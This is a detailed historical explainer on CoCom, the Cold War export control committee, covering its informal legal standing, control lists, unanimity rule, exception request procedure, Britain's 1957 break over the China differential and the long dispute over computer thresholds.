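# Unanimity, exception requests and United States dominance in CoCom

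## What CoCom was and what it controlled

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal body in Paris through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries. It began work in 1950 and dissolved on 31 March 1994, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994). Its members kept common lists of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union, its allies or China without the consent of the rest. The United States did more than any other member to build the committee and keep the lists long, and the other members often resented how it did so. CoCom is a precedent for proposals for allies to jointly control sales of advanced AI chips and models.

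### Members and legal standing

Seven states started the committee in January 1950: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany followed within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, bringing the membership to fifteen. These dates come from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter of an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. Spain joined in the 1980s. Australia joined in April 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, bringing the membership to seventeen. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out to protect their neutrality. Of these four, Sweden and Switzerland mattered most because their firms could supply some of the listed goods. Both governments cooperated with CoCom informally and somewhat unpredictably.

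The United States restricted its own exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948 and then asked European governments, one at a time, to do the same. By mid-1949 American officials had decided that separate talks would not be enough. The Commerce Department's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret staff study, traces CoCom to informal meetings in Paris in October 1949 and dates its first session to February 1950, slightly later than the starting date usually given.

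CoCom began as the working arm of the Consultative Group, a body of ministers that set broad policy. The ministers met rarely, and their group lapsed after France left NATO's military command and declined to appoint a new chairman. That left the work to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists, who met in continuous session in Paris. Their office was small, and senior officials were still discussing its shortage of staff, space and equipment when they met in 1983, according to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 report by a National Academies expert panel.

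CoCom had no founding treaty and possibly no written agreement at all. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed and thought a "gentlemen's agreement" more likely, under which each government would follow the licensing rules that all had accepted. A CIA briefing note, *COCOM*, described the committee as having no charter and no standing under international law. *Export Controls* (1979), an audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office, includes March 1976 testimony to a House subcommittee by the director of the State Department's East-West trade office. The director said that CoCom's actions were in effect recommendations, which were not binding until each government carried them out under its own laws. The committee therefore had no means of punishing a member that ignored it.

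CoCom probably had to be informal to exist at all. In 1949 several European governments doubted that the embargo was legal, and many were following neutral policies that open membership would have compromised. A treaty would also have needed parliamentary approval. Thirty years later West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because other members, the French above all, would not acknowledge it publicly, and because governments would then have to defend the embargo in open debate. European officials described Italy as even more reluctant to admit membership. The Office suspected a connection with the Italian Communist Party, which had won just under a third of the vote at the last general election.

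### The lists and the proscribed destinations

CoCom had three lists. The munitions list covered all military items, and the atomic energy list covered sources of fissionable material, nuclear reactors and reactor components. Members seldom argued about either. Most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items (products and technologies with both civilian and military uses). It included jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

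The same computer can keep a factory's accounts or run calculations for a weapons designer, and the seller has little control over its use after delivery. Its military value is also hard to judge. According to a 1976 report for a US commission on the conduct of foreign policy, quoted by GAO, the Soviet military used time, labour and doctrine in place of large computers, so importing them would have added little. Small special-purpose machines with custom military software would have given it results it could not yet obtain. CoCom members defined what they controlled by technical specification, and specifications for computers quickly became outdated. Members argued for ten years over how capable a computer had to be before they withheld it, until a compromise in the mid-1980s removed lower-level computers from the control list.

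The specifications reflected a looser idea of what made an item "strategic". The Foreign Operations Administration, which ran American policy on allied trade in the early 1950s, defined strategic goods in its 1954 report to Congress, *East-West Trade Trends*, as those that would contribute significantly to the Soviet bloc's power to wage war. Jet planes and cobalt clearly qualified, while suits and butter did not. The agency rejected the argument that bicycles and typewriters should count because anything that helps an economy helps an army, but it conceded that two competent experts could disagree about the cases in between. In 1955 the Commerce Department complained that the other members would control goods of direct military importance but generally not goods that were basic to Soviet industry. Many of the later quarrels in Paris go back to this disagreement.

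By 1979 the industrial list had three grades of control. Members embargoed items in the first grade, limited the quantity they sold of those in the second, and could sell those in the third freely if they monitored the end use and reported the sale to CoCom. The number of embargoed items rose and fell with the Cold War. One set of estimates, which two researchers pieced together from published national lists and private interviews, puts it at 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952 (during the Korean War), 170 in August 1954, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976. The evidence for the 1954 cuts is firmer. Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) cites US National Security Council records showing that the embargo list fell from 270 items to 167 and the quantity-controlled list from 80 to 23.

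CoCom controlled exports to the proscribed destinations, which were the Soviet Union, the communist states of Eastern Europe, and China. The rules sometimes differed between them. During the Korean War, members set up a separate China Committee and restricted trade with China and North Korea more severely than trade with the Soviet Union. This "China differential" lasted until 1957. Members also disagreed about East Germany. West Germans regarded the division of their country as temporary and wanted to keep trading across it, even in some strategic goods, while the other members counted East Germany as part of the Soviet bloc.

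### Listing an item and allowing a sale

CoCom made two main kinds of decision. One was the list review, in which members settled what the embargo covered by adding, removing or redefining items. They held reviews every few years from 1954 and moved to continuous review in 1985. For the review under way in 1979, governments had to submit proposals at least four months in advance, and others could reply with counterproposals. Two rounds of negotiation followed, and a list that everyone accepted took effect after 60 days. The results were mostly modest. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on one review, held when the list had about 120 items, records that members removed five items from the embargo and added five, all of the additions proposed by the United States. Members discussed another 44 items and either redefined them or left them unchanged.

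In an exception request, a member government asked the others to allow one sale of an embargoed item, usually because a firm at home had found a customer. Delegates met every week to consider these requests, and in the mid-1970s they handled more than a thousand a year.

Once CoCom members had removed lower-level computers from the control list, firms in every member country could sell them without CoCom's approval. An exception for a computer still on the list covered only that sale, and the next exporter with a similar machine had to apply separately. Both decisions required unanimity, so a single government could keep an item under embargo or block a sale.

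Governments could license sales of less advanced versions of certain listed items without first going to the committee, and report them afterwards. These sales were called administrative exceptions. The general term for this freedom to decide without other members' consent is national discretion. In 1979 GAO put administrative exceptions at about $100 million a year, compared with about $200 million for exception requests.

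### Why the allies joined

When CoCom began, Western Europe depended partly on American aid. The Marshall Plan, the US programme for European recovery, was at its height, and the 1948 law behind it already called for recipients to take limited parallel action on exports. Congress tied aid to export controls much more explicitly in October 1951 with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama. Under the Act, an American administrator listed goods to embargo, and the United States was to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly allowed a shipment of them to the Soviet bloc. The President could waive this penalty if ending aid would clearly harm American security, but not for shipments of arms or atomic energy materials.

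Presidents always waived the penalty. In August 1953, Eisenhower continued aid to France, West Germany, Norway and Britain despite shipments they had permitted. The Foreign Operations Administration estimated that aid recipients knowingly let through about $15 million of embargoed goods over 1952 and 1953, a small part of the $2.7 billion in total exports from non-communist countries to the bloc. Roughly three-quarters of the $15 million fulfilled commitments made before the American embargo lists existed. An exception granted by CoCom also gave the President grounds for a waiver.

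The evidence is less clear on how far the threat of losing aid explains allied cooperation. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that enormous American economic leverage had created CoCom and held it together in its early years. The Commerce Department's staff study attributed cooperation more to shared fears of the Soviet Union and patient American persuasion, with Marshall aid making agreement easier. The department had an interest in describing the programme as voluntary, but other evidence partly supports the study. The committee was almost two years old when the Battle Act passed, so the Act cannot explain its founding, although aid might. Mastanduno also concludes from the diplomatic papers that the State Department, which opposed coercing the allies, prevailed over Commerce and Defense officials who had suggested it in 1950.

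Any force the threat had weakened quickly. The figures below come from a table that the Office of Technology Assessment took from the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, with the trade totals added up.

| Millions of dollars | 1949 | 1955 |
|---|---:|---:|
| US economic aid to Western Europe | 6,276.0 | 464.4 |
| US military aid to Western Europe | none | 1,541.2 |
| Total aid, as printed | 6,276.0 | 2,007.6 |
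| Western European exports to Eastern Europe | 832.4 | 1,100.1 |
| Western European imports from Eastern Europe | 1,011.7 | 1,357.9 |
| Total East-West trade | 1,844.1 | 2,458.0 |

In 1949 American aid was worth 3.4 times as much as Western Europe's whole trade with the East. In 1955 it was worth about four-fifths as much as that trade, which exceeded aid for the first time. The comparison is rough, because aid is a transfer, whereas a country gains only part of the value of what it trades. Aid in 1955 may therefore still have been worth more to Western Europe than the eastern trade. The composition of aid had changed more drastically. Economic aid had fallen by 93 per cent, and most of the remaining aid was military, which Washington could hardly withdraw without weakening its own defence in Europe. (The printed aid total for 1955 is $2 million more than the sum of its parts.)

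In 1957 one member decided on its own to relax its controls on a proscribed country to the level that applied to other proscribed countries. The remaining members believed they had no alternative and went along, even though, GAO noted, the United States was still providing significant aid.

### Secrecy and the surviving evidence

CoCom did not publish its lists, its decisions or the arguments behind them. The contents of the industrial list were nonetheless widely known. Some members published national lists that were almost identical, and the American list marked the items that the United States controlled alone, so removing those items left roughly CoCom's list. But exporters in the 1980s found it harder to learn the reasons for CoCom's decisions than the reasons for their own government's. Congress also lacked information about CoCom. Mastanduno cites a September 1952 letter from Representative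 Battle in a dispute with the executive branch in which CoCom's secrecy played a part.

Most of what outsiders know about CoCom comes from American sources. GAO's auditors reviewed US files on a sample of exception requests. The Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and business people in West Germany, France and Japan, but acknowledged that its results were impressionistic and that it had not sought a representative sample. The National Academies panel also relied partly on visits abroad. Archives have slowly added to this record. The Commerce Department's 1955 study stayed closed until 2001, and the George H. W. Bush library processed its files on CoCom policy, *Records on NSR-22 (National Security Review 22)* (2007), almost two decades after the events. The State Department's one-page briefing, *Fact sheet*, came out only in 2013.

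A few of the committee's own papers have become available in American collections. CoCom's *Record of Statement by the United States Delegate* (1960), released in 1998, lists nine of the fifteen member delegations as present. That fits a complaint in the 1955 study that most members kept no comparable permanent delegation in Paris, supplied little technical or intelligence support, and took part mainly when their own interests were at stake.

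The evidence is therefore uneven. It is good on American conduct, because US auditors had access to the files and published findings that embarrassed their own government. Evidence about other governments' motives is mostly second-hand, from interviews with Americans or American reports of what was said in Paris. Counts of requests and refusals exist for some years, but nobody has a reliable count of covert sales. American executives often accused French, West German and Japanese firms of evading the rules, usually on anecdotal or circumstantial evidence. US officials who knew more treated the details as highly sensitive and raised them privately with the governments concerned.

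## What the unanimity rule let one member block

A proposal in CoCom passed only if every member government agreed to it, so a refusal by Denmark counted as much as one by the United States. When a proposal failed, the existing arrangement continued, which made a veto most useful to a government that was content with that arrangement. The existing arrangement differed depending on whether members were considering adding an item to the list, removing one or allowing a single sale.

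### What happened when members did not agree

Any member could keep a new item off the common list by refusing to agree to it. Firms could then go on selling the item unless their own government stopped them, so the veto protected members that wanted to trade. In November 1962, the United States tried to delay the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe, by stopping allied sales of large-diameter steel pipe. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* recounts that American officials knew Britain would not agree in CoCom, so they took the embargo to NATO instead. West Germany, over which Washington had the most leverage, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO directive, and the United States could not stop Italy or Japan (which was not in NATO) from selling similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year.

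A government that could not get an item listed could still control it at home. According to GAO, in 1979 the United States unilaterally controlled 38 categories of industrial goods, in addition to the 105 on CoCom's industrial list. CoCom members had once jointly controlled at least one of those 38. In 1972 they removed certain chemical fluids used in aerosols, dry cleaning and air conditioning from CoCom's atomic energy list, because European producers, some of them in communist countries, made them widely. The United States kept its own controls because the fluids can also be used in uranium enrichment, and American firms lost sales to foreign competitors.

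Members had to agree unanimously to remove an item from the list or narrow its definition, so a single objection kept the embargo in place. GAO concluded that this gave the United States a veto over any loosening of the controls. Exception requests also needed unanimous agreement, so one member could block a sale. In 1972 a Japanese computer firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take computers to China as gifts on his visit that September. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it (Gong, 2025, *Computers for China*).

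Any one member could veto adding a good to CoCom's control list, which kept trade in it open, or veto removing a good, which kept trade in it closed. The list drew mainly on the American one, so the United States, which wanted the most controls, started with many of them already in place.

### An invented committee of three

A small example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose a committee has three members. Member A wants to embargo 90 items, B wants the same 90 plus 10 more, and C wants B's 100 plus another 50. They vote on each item separately, and every change needs all three votes.

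Suppose members A, B and C want to control 90, 100 and 150 items respectively, and any change to the list needs all three to agree. If the committee inherits a list of 150 items, A and B would both like to drop 50 of them, but C refuses. If it inherits a list of 90, B and C would both like to add ten, but A refuses. At 120, C blocks every cut and A blocks every addition. Any list between A's 90 items and C's 150 therefore stays as it is, because every change would make at least one member worse off. The list changes only if it starts outside that range. If it starts at 170, all three would agree to drop the 20 items that none of them wants, and if it starts at 60, all three would agree to add the 30 missing items that they all want.

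Under majority voting the committee would end with 100 items whatever list it started with, because at least two members want each of those items and only C wants any of the other 50.

Unanimity preserves whatever list the members inherit, whether long or short, and CoCom's members inherited a long one from the Korean War. But in 1958, after five months of argument, they cut the embargo from 181 items to 118 and lifted all their limits on quantities, according to Time's *Cutting the List*. The invented committee could not make a cut like that unless C changed its mind. Unlike A, B and C, CoCom's members could trade a concession on one item for a concession on another, and they could threaten to ignore the list. The example also assumes that each government knows what it wants and proposes it in time, which was not always true of CoCom's members.

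### Five electronic items in 1959–60

The list review that began in October 1959 ended in deadlock over five electronic items. Britain was particularly interested in two of them, which covered radio transmitters and communications, navigation and radar equipment. The United States would not remove these from the list but tentatively agreed to redefine parts of them. It considered the other three (radio communications equipment, line communications equipment and communication cable) much more dangerous, because the Soviet bloc could use them in air defence for early warning and for guiding interceptors from the ground.

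Most other members wanted to allow sales of those three items for non-strategic uses and to notify CoCom afterwards. The United States insisted on consultation before each sale. The others rejected this because they expected the Americans to object to most requests. Members delayed the new list by a month, to 1 February 1960, hoping for a compromise. The United States used the time to strengthen its position with Turkey, the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada.

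France then refused to accept the compromise on Britain's two items unless the United States also settled on the other three. The United States would not, and all five stayed under embargo, according to the State Department's account of the review. France wanted fewer controls, but its refusal kept the embargo on two items that even the United States had been ready to relax controls on. Any member could use its veto in this way to press for a wider bargain, with the same risk if the bargain failed.

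### Items that nobody proposed to remove in 1978–79

In the 1978–79 review, some items were likely to stay on the list although no government had defended them, because members could not negotiate over an item that no government had raised. Governments made initial proposals on 82 of the 105 items on the industrial list, which left 23 to continue unchanged. Initial proposals were due in Paris by 2 June 1978 and counterproposals by 18 August, and formal negotiations began on 2 October.

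GAO followed several unnamed items through the American preparations. On 2 May 1978, a group of government experts reported that one item had limited uses, that some communist countries could already make it and that CoCom should drop it. Officials had a draft proposal ten days later. A State Department representative said there was too little time to review and finish it, so the United States never submitted it. No other member had made a proposal on the item, and GAO expected it to stay on the list.

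Other expert recommendations failed for different reasons. One group advised removing an item because manufacturers in many countries sold it, but the interagency working group called the report unworkable and sent nothing to Paris. Four other governments asked for looser control of that item, though not its removal, and the United States later broadly supported their requests. In another case, intelligence on what was available in the Soviet Union persuaded even the Defense Department that CoCom could drop the item. Officials then failed to agree on its military uses, and in August the United States objected to parts of another member's proposal to ease the controls.

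The experts' reports were mostly about two months late, because the work had no separate funding and came second to their regular duties. American agencies also tried to agree unanimously among themselves, and their disagreements delayed some of the proposals to CoCom. The deadline was not absolute, since Washington submitted one proposal 24 days late, on an item that accounted for about half of all export control cases. An item that mattered less to officials could miss the review and wait two or three years for the next one. GAO published in March 1979, before the negotiations ended, so it could report only what was likely to happen to these items. Its evidence on why the United States made no proposal is much firmer, because the auditors traced the drafts and spoke to the people responsible.

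In this review an item could stay on the list because the strictest member had not finished its paperwork, whereas in the invented committee an item stays because C wants it there. The United States also tended to propose more control. Only three of its proposals on 39 existing items would have freed a whole category, and it asked CoCom to add 16 new items.

### The long dispute over computers

Computer technology kept changing while CoCom's definition of a controlled computer stayed frozen. CoCom members first controlled computer sales to communist countries in 1958, according to Gong, and were quarrelling over them well before the ten-year dispute that ended in the mid-1980s. In October 1968 Japan's foreign ministry told the State Department that it would not accept tighter controls on computers for China. At CoCom that month, the American delegates argued that China should get no computer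 covered by the committee's definition, because computers could make nuclear warheads more efficient and missiles more accurate. In November Britain proposed relaxing the controls on computers that buyers did not intend for space exploration or weapons work, but the United States objected again.

Members who disagreed about a slowly changing product, such as copper wire, could leave its definition alone for years and still control much the same trade. Computers changed faster, so a fixed technical limit covered more and more ordinary machines as they became more powerful. By 1978 manufacturers were putting microprocessors into sewing machines and microwave ovens, and Commerce Department officials pointed out that hobby shops sold even the most advanced microprocessors over the counter. The Defense Department still worried that communist buyers would purchase some products to take the microprocessors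 out.

An American advisory report suggested a way around the problem, which officials called indexing: the technical limit would rise with the state of the art between list reviews, without a fresh decision each time. In 1978 the United States proposed to CoCom that members lift controls on the less sophisticated microprocessors and index the limit for the more sophisticated ones. When members cannot agree to change a fixed limit, the embargo covers a growing share of the machines on sale, whereas an indexed limit keeps the embargo on the leading ones.

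The compromise that removed lower-level computers from the list came during a wider overhaul of the controls, which ministers approved in 1985. The National Academies panel reported that members also added certain machine tools, dry docks, robotics, software and equipment for making semiconductors. It is unclear whether they explicitly traded the removals for the additions. But such a package is easier to pass unanimously than a single cut, because a government that gives way on computers can gain something on machine tools.

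### How Britain ended the China differential

Britain broke ranks in 1957 over the China differential, the stricter set of controls on trade with China. CoCom's members had cut their Soviet lists in 1954 but left the China controls unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. The United States then blocked every attempt to revise the China controls for more than two years, according to Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (1957).

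Britain had been ready to act alone at the end of 1955. The American Secretary of State, Dulles, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, warned the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, that unilateral action would bring "a collapse of the entire cooperative structure" and much ill feeling between their countries. Macmillan agreed to wait for talks in Washington. The following May, with nothing settled, the British government told Parliament that it would use the exceptions procedure more often for sales to China of goods not on the Soviet lists (Hansard, 1956). Selwyn Lloyd, Macmillan's successor as Foreign Secretary, said in January 1957 that any relaxation needed consultation with allies but that the procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

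By Kalijarvi's figures, members presented exceptions for embargoed goods worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Some of these sales did not face a veto. CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) explains that for items on a special China list and a few others, members only had to notify the committee after the sale, and that they used this route most freely in the second half of 1956. The American veto had kept the China list formally intact, but other members sold more and more of the goods on it.

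Formal bargaining began on 7 May 1957. France proposed ending the differential within six months to a year, and the United States proposed freeing many items in return for tighter control of the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support. On 21 May a small group of other delegations offered a compromise, which the United States and a majority of members accepted two days later. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, while Japan and Canada gave no opinion. According to *Trade With China*, a newspaper report from London dated 22 May, a British minister had already told the Commons that the government would reconsider its whole position if it could not reach agreement with Washington.

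On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. Goods embargoed to both would stay embargoed. He expected most other members to follow, and an opposition MP complained that the talks had already lasted three years, according to Hansard (1957).

The other members went along, and the collapse that Dulles had predicted did not follow. President Eisenhower told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in the differential, but he did not call for abolishing it completely. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, written later that month, Macmillan said the split seemed to have caused little trouble in Congress or the press. The reaction may have been mild partly because the stakes were small. The CIA estimated that bringing the China controls down to the Soviet level would save China about $35 million a year in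 prices and transport, when its trade with non-communist countries was worth nearly $1 billion.

Britain's decision changed what an American veto could achieve. In the invented example, C can hold the list at 150 items only while A and B obey it. Once A is willing to sell the extra items anyway, C has to choose between a shorter list that all three enforce and a longer one that A ignores. The large cut of 1958 came a year after the break over China, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, because East-West relations and commercial pressure in Europe were also changing. Britain's action did not permanently end special treatment of China. Gong records that members introduced a new differential in 1969, with a harder procedure for 42 items when sold to China than to the Soviet Union, and that by March 1975 they had removed every item from it except the computer.

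### Sales outside the veto

CoCom also had a recognised way for a member to defy a refusal over a single sale. The member could declare a national interest exception and go ahead. A State Department official, speaking to the Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years. That is far fewer than the number of refusals, which reached 31 in 1977 alone. Members almost never defied the committee openly, even though it could not punish them.

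Member governments did not always accept a veto, but far more often, the Office found, a difficult case never reached CoCom. Sometimes a government decided that the sale did not need the committee's approval. In other cases it preferred to settle the matter with other governments at the highest political level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. The Harrier was a combat aircraft, so it fell under the munitions list. French officials criticised the British for calling it defensive, a distinction they considered academic. By going to heads of government first, Britain avoided submitting a formal request that any of the fourteen other delegations could have vetoed.

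Because governments kept an unknown number of cases out of CoCom, a count of vetoes understates how often members disagreed, and a count of national interest exceptions understates how often they got round the rule. The British example also suggests that keeping cases out of CoCom suited some members better than others. A large ally with easy access to the White House could hope to settle a fighter sale privately, while a smaller one probably had less chance.

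### Whether removal should have needed everyone's consent

CoCom's decisions did not legally bind its members, so the Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that they had to be unanimous. If a majority had listed a machine tool against the wishes of the country that made it, that country's government would have had no duty to stop the sales, and its firms could have taken the orders that firms elsewhere turned down. The pipe embargo of 1962 came close to testing this argument, and Britain behaved much as the argument predicts. In late 1977, American officials told their partners that no participant could impose its view against the shared view of the others without putting CoCom's survival in doubt, but GAO thought that the United States kept trying to do so.

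The National Academies panel accepted this argument in 1987 for additions to the list but called unanimity "an unnecessary obstacle" to removals. It warned that a single objection could leave the other members paying lip service to a control they no longer believed in and might later undermine through lax enforcement. In *Recommendations of the Panel*, it formally recommended that removal no longer require unanimity, but did not say how many votes should be enough. It also proposed a sunset provision for lower-level items, which would drop off the list after four years unless members justified and agreed to keep them.

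The invented committee shows that these two proposals would have different effects. The table assumes that members vote honestly on each item and that nobody ignores the result.

| Rule | List that starts at 150 items | List that starts at 90 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every change needs unanimity | 150 | 90 |
| Additions need unanimity, removals a majority | 100 | 90 |
| Every change needs a majority | 100 | 100 |
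| Items lapse unless all members renew them | 90 | 90 |

Majority removal shifts the power to keep an item on the list from C to B, the member in the middle. A sunset rule with unanimous renewal shifts it to A, which can end any control by declining to renew it. A general sunset would thus have given the least strict member of CoCom as much power over the list as the strictest member had held. The panel avoided most of this effect by limiting its sunset to lower-level items.

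The panel had the better argument on removals. If a control works only while governments consent to it, their consent matters as much in its tenth year as in its first. Requiring unanimity for additions ensures that every member agrees at the start, but requiring it for removals keeps the control in force after all but one have changed their minds, when by this reasoning it will fail. The panel presented lax enforcement as a risk and did not count cases, although officials in Europe and Asia had told it that the list covered more than CoCom could enforce. The China trade of 1954–56 is stronger evidence. While the United States refused to shorten the China list, other members moved a growing volume of goods through the exceptions procedure, until one of them gave up the stricter list altogether.

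Easier removal would still have had drawbacks. A government may agree to list something its own firms sell because another government gives way elsewhere, and such a bargain is worth less if a majority can later undo one side of it. The lone objector may also be the best informed. The panel found that other members worked less than the United States on deciding what to control, and that pressure from exporters often shaped their positions. A simple majority might have removed an item from the list mainly because its members' firms wanted to sell it. Requiring all but two members to agree to a removal, for example, would have reduced that danger while still preventing a single government from keeping an item on the list.

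Cautious governments may have refused to list some items because they could not be sure of getting them removed later. There is no direct evidence of how often this happened, but if it did, the harder it was to remove items, the fewer new controls the United States could obtain.

A member that lost a vote on removal could have kept its own national control, as the United States did with the chemical fluids. The panel wanted such cases to be rare. It advised that members generally should not control a new item alone if they could not agree unanimously to control it. If a government imposed a control alone because it believed a critical security interest was at stake, the panel suggested that CoCom countries report their Soviet-bloc sales of that item, so that all of them could see whether that country's restraint was having any effect.

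## How an exception request was made and decided

Suppose that in 1978 a British firm wanted to sell a mid-sized computer to a chemical works in Poland. If the computer was on the industrial list, the firm needed an export licence. Unless the computer was one of the less advanced models, the British government needed the consent of the fourteen other members before granting the licence. The request followed a set procedure, and at several points other governments could stop the sale, delay it or attach conditions.

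### From the exporter to Paris and back

The firm applied to its own government because CoCom did not deal with exporters, as Raanan explains in *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (1991), an article on the committee's history and legal standing. British officials first checked whether the list covered the computer and whether they could license it themselves as an administrative exception. If they could not but supported the sale, their delegation submitted an exception request in Paris. If they opposed the sale, they refused the licence and the case went no further. GAO reported in 1990 that the United States also sent an application to CoCom only after its own departments had reviewed it and agreed to back it.

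The other governments then considered the request. Most delegates could decide such cases themselves, but GAO found in 1979 that the American delegate and at least one other could not. In Washington the request went to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade and to specialists in the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments. If they disagreed, State tried to settle the matter informally or took it to the Economic Defense Advisory Committee, which included those four departments and the Treasury, with the CIA as an adviser. A dispute could go from staff to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. State could not answer CoCom until the departments agreed, so an objection from the Defense Department alone could delay a British sale to Poland.

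Smaller governments had fewer technical experts and often asked advisers from industry to evaluate requests, after removing proprietary details. The National Academies panel, which described this practice in 1987, also noted that CoCom had not computerised its past decisions or made them easy for members to consult. The panel proposed a file of precedents that would record each decision, the goods and the buyer.

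At the weekly meeting in Paris, a delegate could approve the request in full, approve part of it, reject it or reserve an opinion. Consensus required only that nobody dissent, according to *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991), a chapter of a National Academies report, so a government with doubts could let a sale through without endorsing it. CoCom then told the British government the result, and Britain granted or refused the licence under its own law.

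### The timetable

In 1973 CoCom's members negotiated deadlines for this process. They were to decide a request 18 days after a government submitted it. If they had not decided by then, they automatically took up the request again two weeks later. After that they could extend the discussion a week at a time, for as long as the applicant government agreed.

A delegate whose government was not ready could reserve its opinion, which delayed the decision. The applicant could in principle refuse another extension, but it had little reason to, since the request would fail without every member's consent. The timetable therefore put little pressure on slow governments, and the United States missed the deadlines more often than any other member.

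### Three levels of treatment

The amount of scrutiny depended on how advanced the item was. By the 1980s, members treated listed items at three levels:

- **Administrative exception.** A government could license the item at national discretion and report the sale to CoCom afterwards.
- **Favourable consideration.** The request went to CoCom, but members presumed that they would approve it for a suitable buyer and use. A government that opposed the sale had to show why it should not go ahead.
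- **Full review.** Members presumed an embargo, and the sale could go ahead only if they approved it unanimously. CoCom documents called this the general exception level.

All of CoCom's decisions formally required consensus, so favourable consideration differed from full review mainly in who had to make the case. A government could block a sale under full review simply by remaining unconvinced, but under favourable consideration it had to give an argument that the others could examine.

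For computers, the dividing lines depended mainly on the "processing data rate", a measure of how many bits a machine could process per second. The limits below are the American reading of CoCom's rules. The 1985 limits come from *Briefing Materials on U.S. Export Controls* (1985), a guide for exporters by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The 1990 limits, which applied to sales to the Soviet Union, come from GAO.

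| Treatment | 1985, million bits per second | 1990, million bits per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| No prior approval needed | below 2 | below 6.5 (personal computers: up to 69) |
| Administrative exception | 2 to 28 | 6.5 to 54 |
| Favourable consideration | 28 to 48 | 54 to 78 |
| Full review | above 48 | above 78 |

The 1985 limits, which followed a list review completed in July 1984, moved many machines to a lower level of control. The Apple IIc, a small personal computer, no longer needed an American licence. The VAX 11/750, a minicomputer, moved from full review to favourable consideration, while the faster VAX 11/780 stayed at full review. The threshold for full review then rose by about 60 per cent in five years, but ordinary computers improved faster. By 1990, personal computers with Intel's 386 processor, most graphics workstations and almost all mainframes were above the threshold,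 so a sale of desktop machines to Moscow could require the consent of seventeen governments.

Other products had fewer levels of review. In 1990, telecommunications equipment and machine tools had no favourable consideration level, and most of what manufacturers were making in both categories required full review.

Members often disagreed about which level applied, according to the National Academies panel. Two governments could read the same technical description differently, one concluding that it could license the machine without CoCom's approval and the other that approval was required. The exporting government made the first judgement, so if it chose the lower level, the others might learn of the sale only from a later report. Commerce Department officials told GAO that the United States had reviewed items that governments could license on their own much more carefully than other members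 had, and until April 1990 the Defense Department examined every licence application for the Soviet Union, including those for the least advanced listed goods.

Governments could notify CoCom instead of requesting an exception for spare parts and servicing, sales of small value, and equipment that a firm sent abroad temporarily for a demonstration. Where CoCom limited goods by quantity, a firm could need an exception to sell more than the limit.

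### What governments tested

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* explains that Washington judged allied requests by the same criteria as licence applications from American firms. These criteria covered the item's technical performance, its intended use, its user and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. There is much less evidence about how other members reached their decisions.

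Engineers compared the item's performance with the limits on the list and judged how much it could help a military. They looked hardest at technical data, because a buyer who learned how to make a product would no longer need to import it. They also considered whether the equipment suited its stated purpose, and would have questioned a factory that ordered far more computing power than its accounting required. In the late 1980s, officials searched intelligence databases for links between the buyer and the armed forces.

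Availability elsewhere was the hardest test to apply. If the Polish chemical works could buy a comparable computer from a country outside CoCom, refusing the request would lose the British firm a sale without keeping such a computer from Poland. But officials had to decide what counted as comparable. GAO pointed out that a very strict standard would make the test meaningless, since no foreign product would qualify, while a very loose one would undermine the controls. In 1979 it could not establish that American officials had any clear standard. In March 1985 the Commerce Department proposed one that required foreign goods to be of comparable quality and available in large enough quantities to meet the proscribed countries' needs. Even if the department found that the goods were available, it could refuse a licence on national security grounds.

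Under these tests, members could also approve a request with conditions. They could restrict who used the equipment and for what, or ask the exporter to substitute a less powerful machine. American officials sometimes also required the exporter to accept inspections. Conditions let a cautious government consent to a sale it would otherwise have blocked, but members often had to argue over them, and the National Academies panel listed these disagreements among the main problems with the procedure.

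### The value of approved exceptions

Members approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. Inflation explains only a small part of this increase, since the total grew more than nineteenfold. The figures for the later years, including the share of computers, come from a presidential report to Congress reproduced in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*.

| Year | All approved exceptions, $ million | Approved computers, $ million | Computers' share as printed, per cent |
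|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1973 | 106 | 80 | 50 |
| 1974 | 119 | 120 | 66 |
| 1975 | 185 | 147 | 64 |
| 1976 | 162 | 123 | 52 |
| 1977 | 214 | 168 | 63 |

Computers made up at least half of the trade under exceptions, whether measured by the printed shares or the dollar figures. The printed shares range from half to two-thirds, but dividing the dollar value of computers by that of all exceptions gives between 75 and 80 per cent in every year except 1974, when the computer figure is $1 million higher than the total. The shares must be based on a different total. The computer figures also leave out four very large sales that members approved in 1973–75 but that never took place. According to Raanan, most of the exceptions in this period were for low-performance machines with a clear civilian use.

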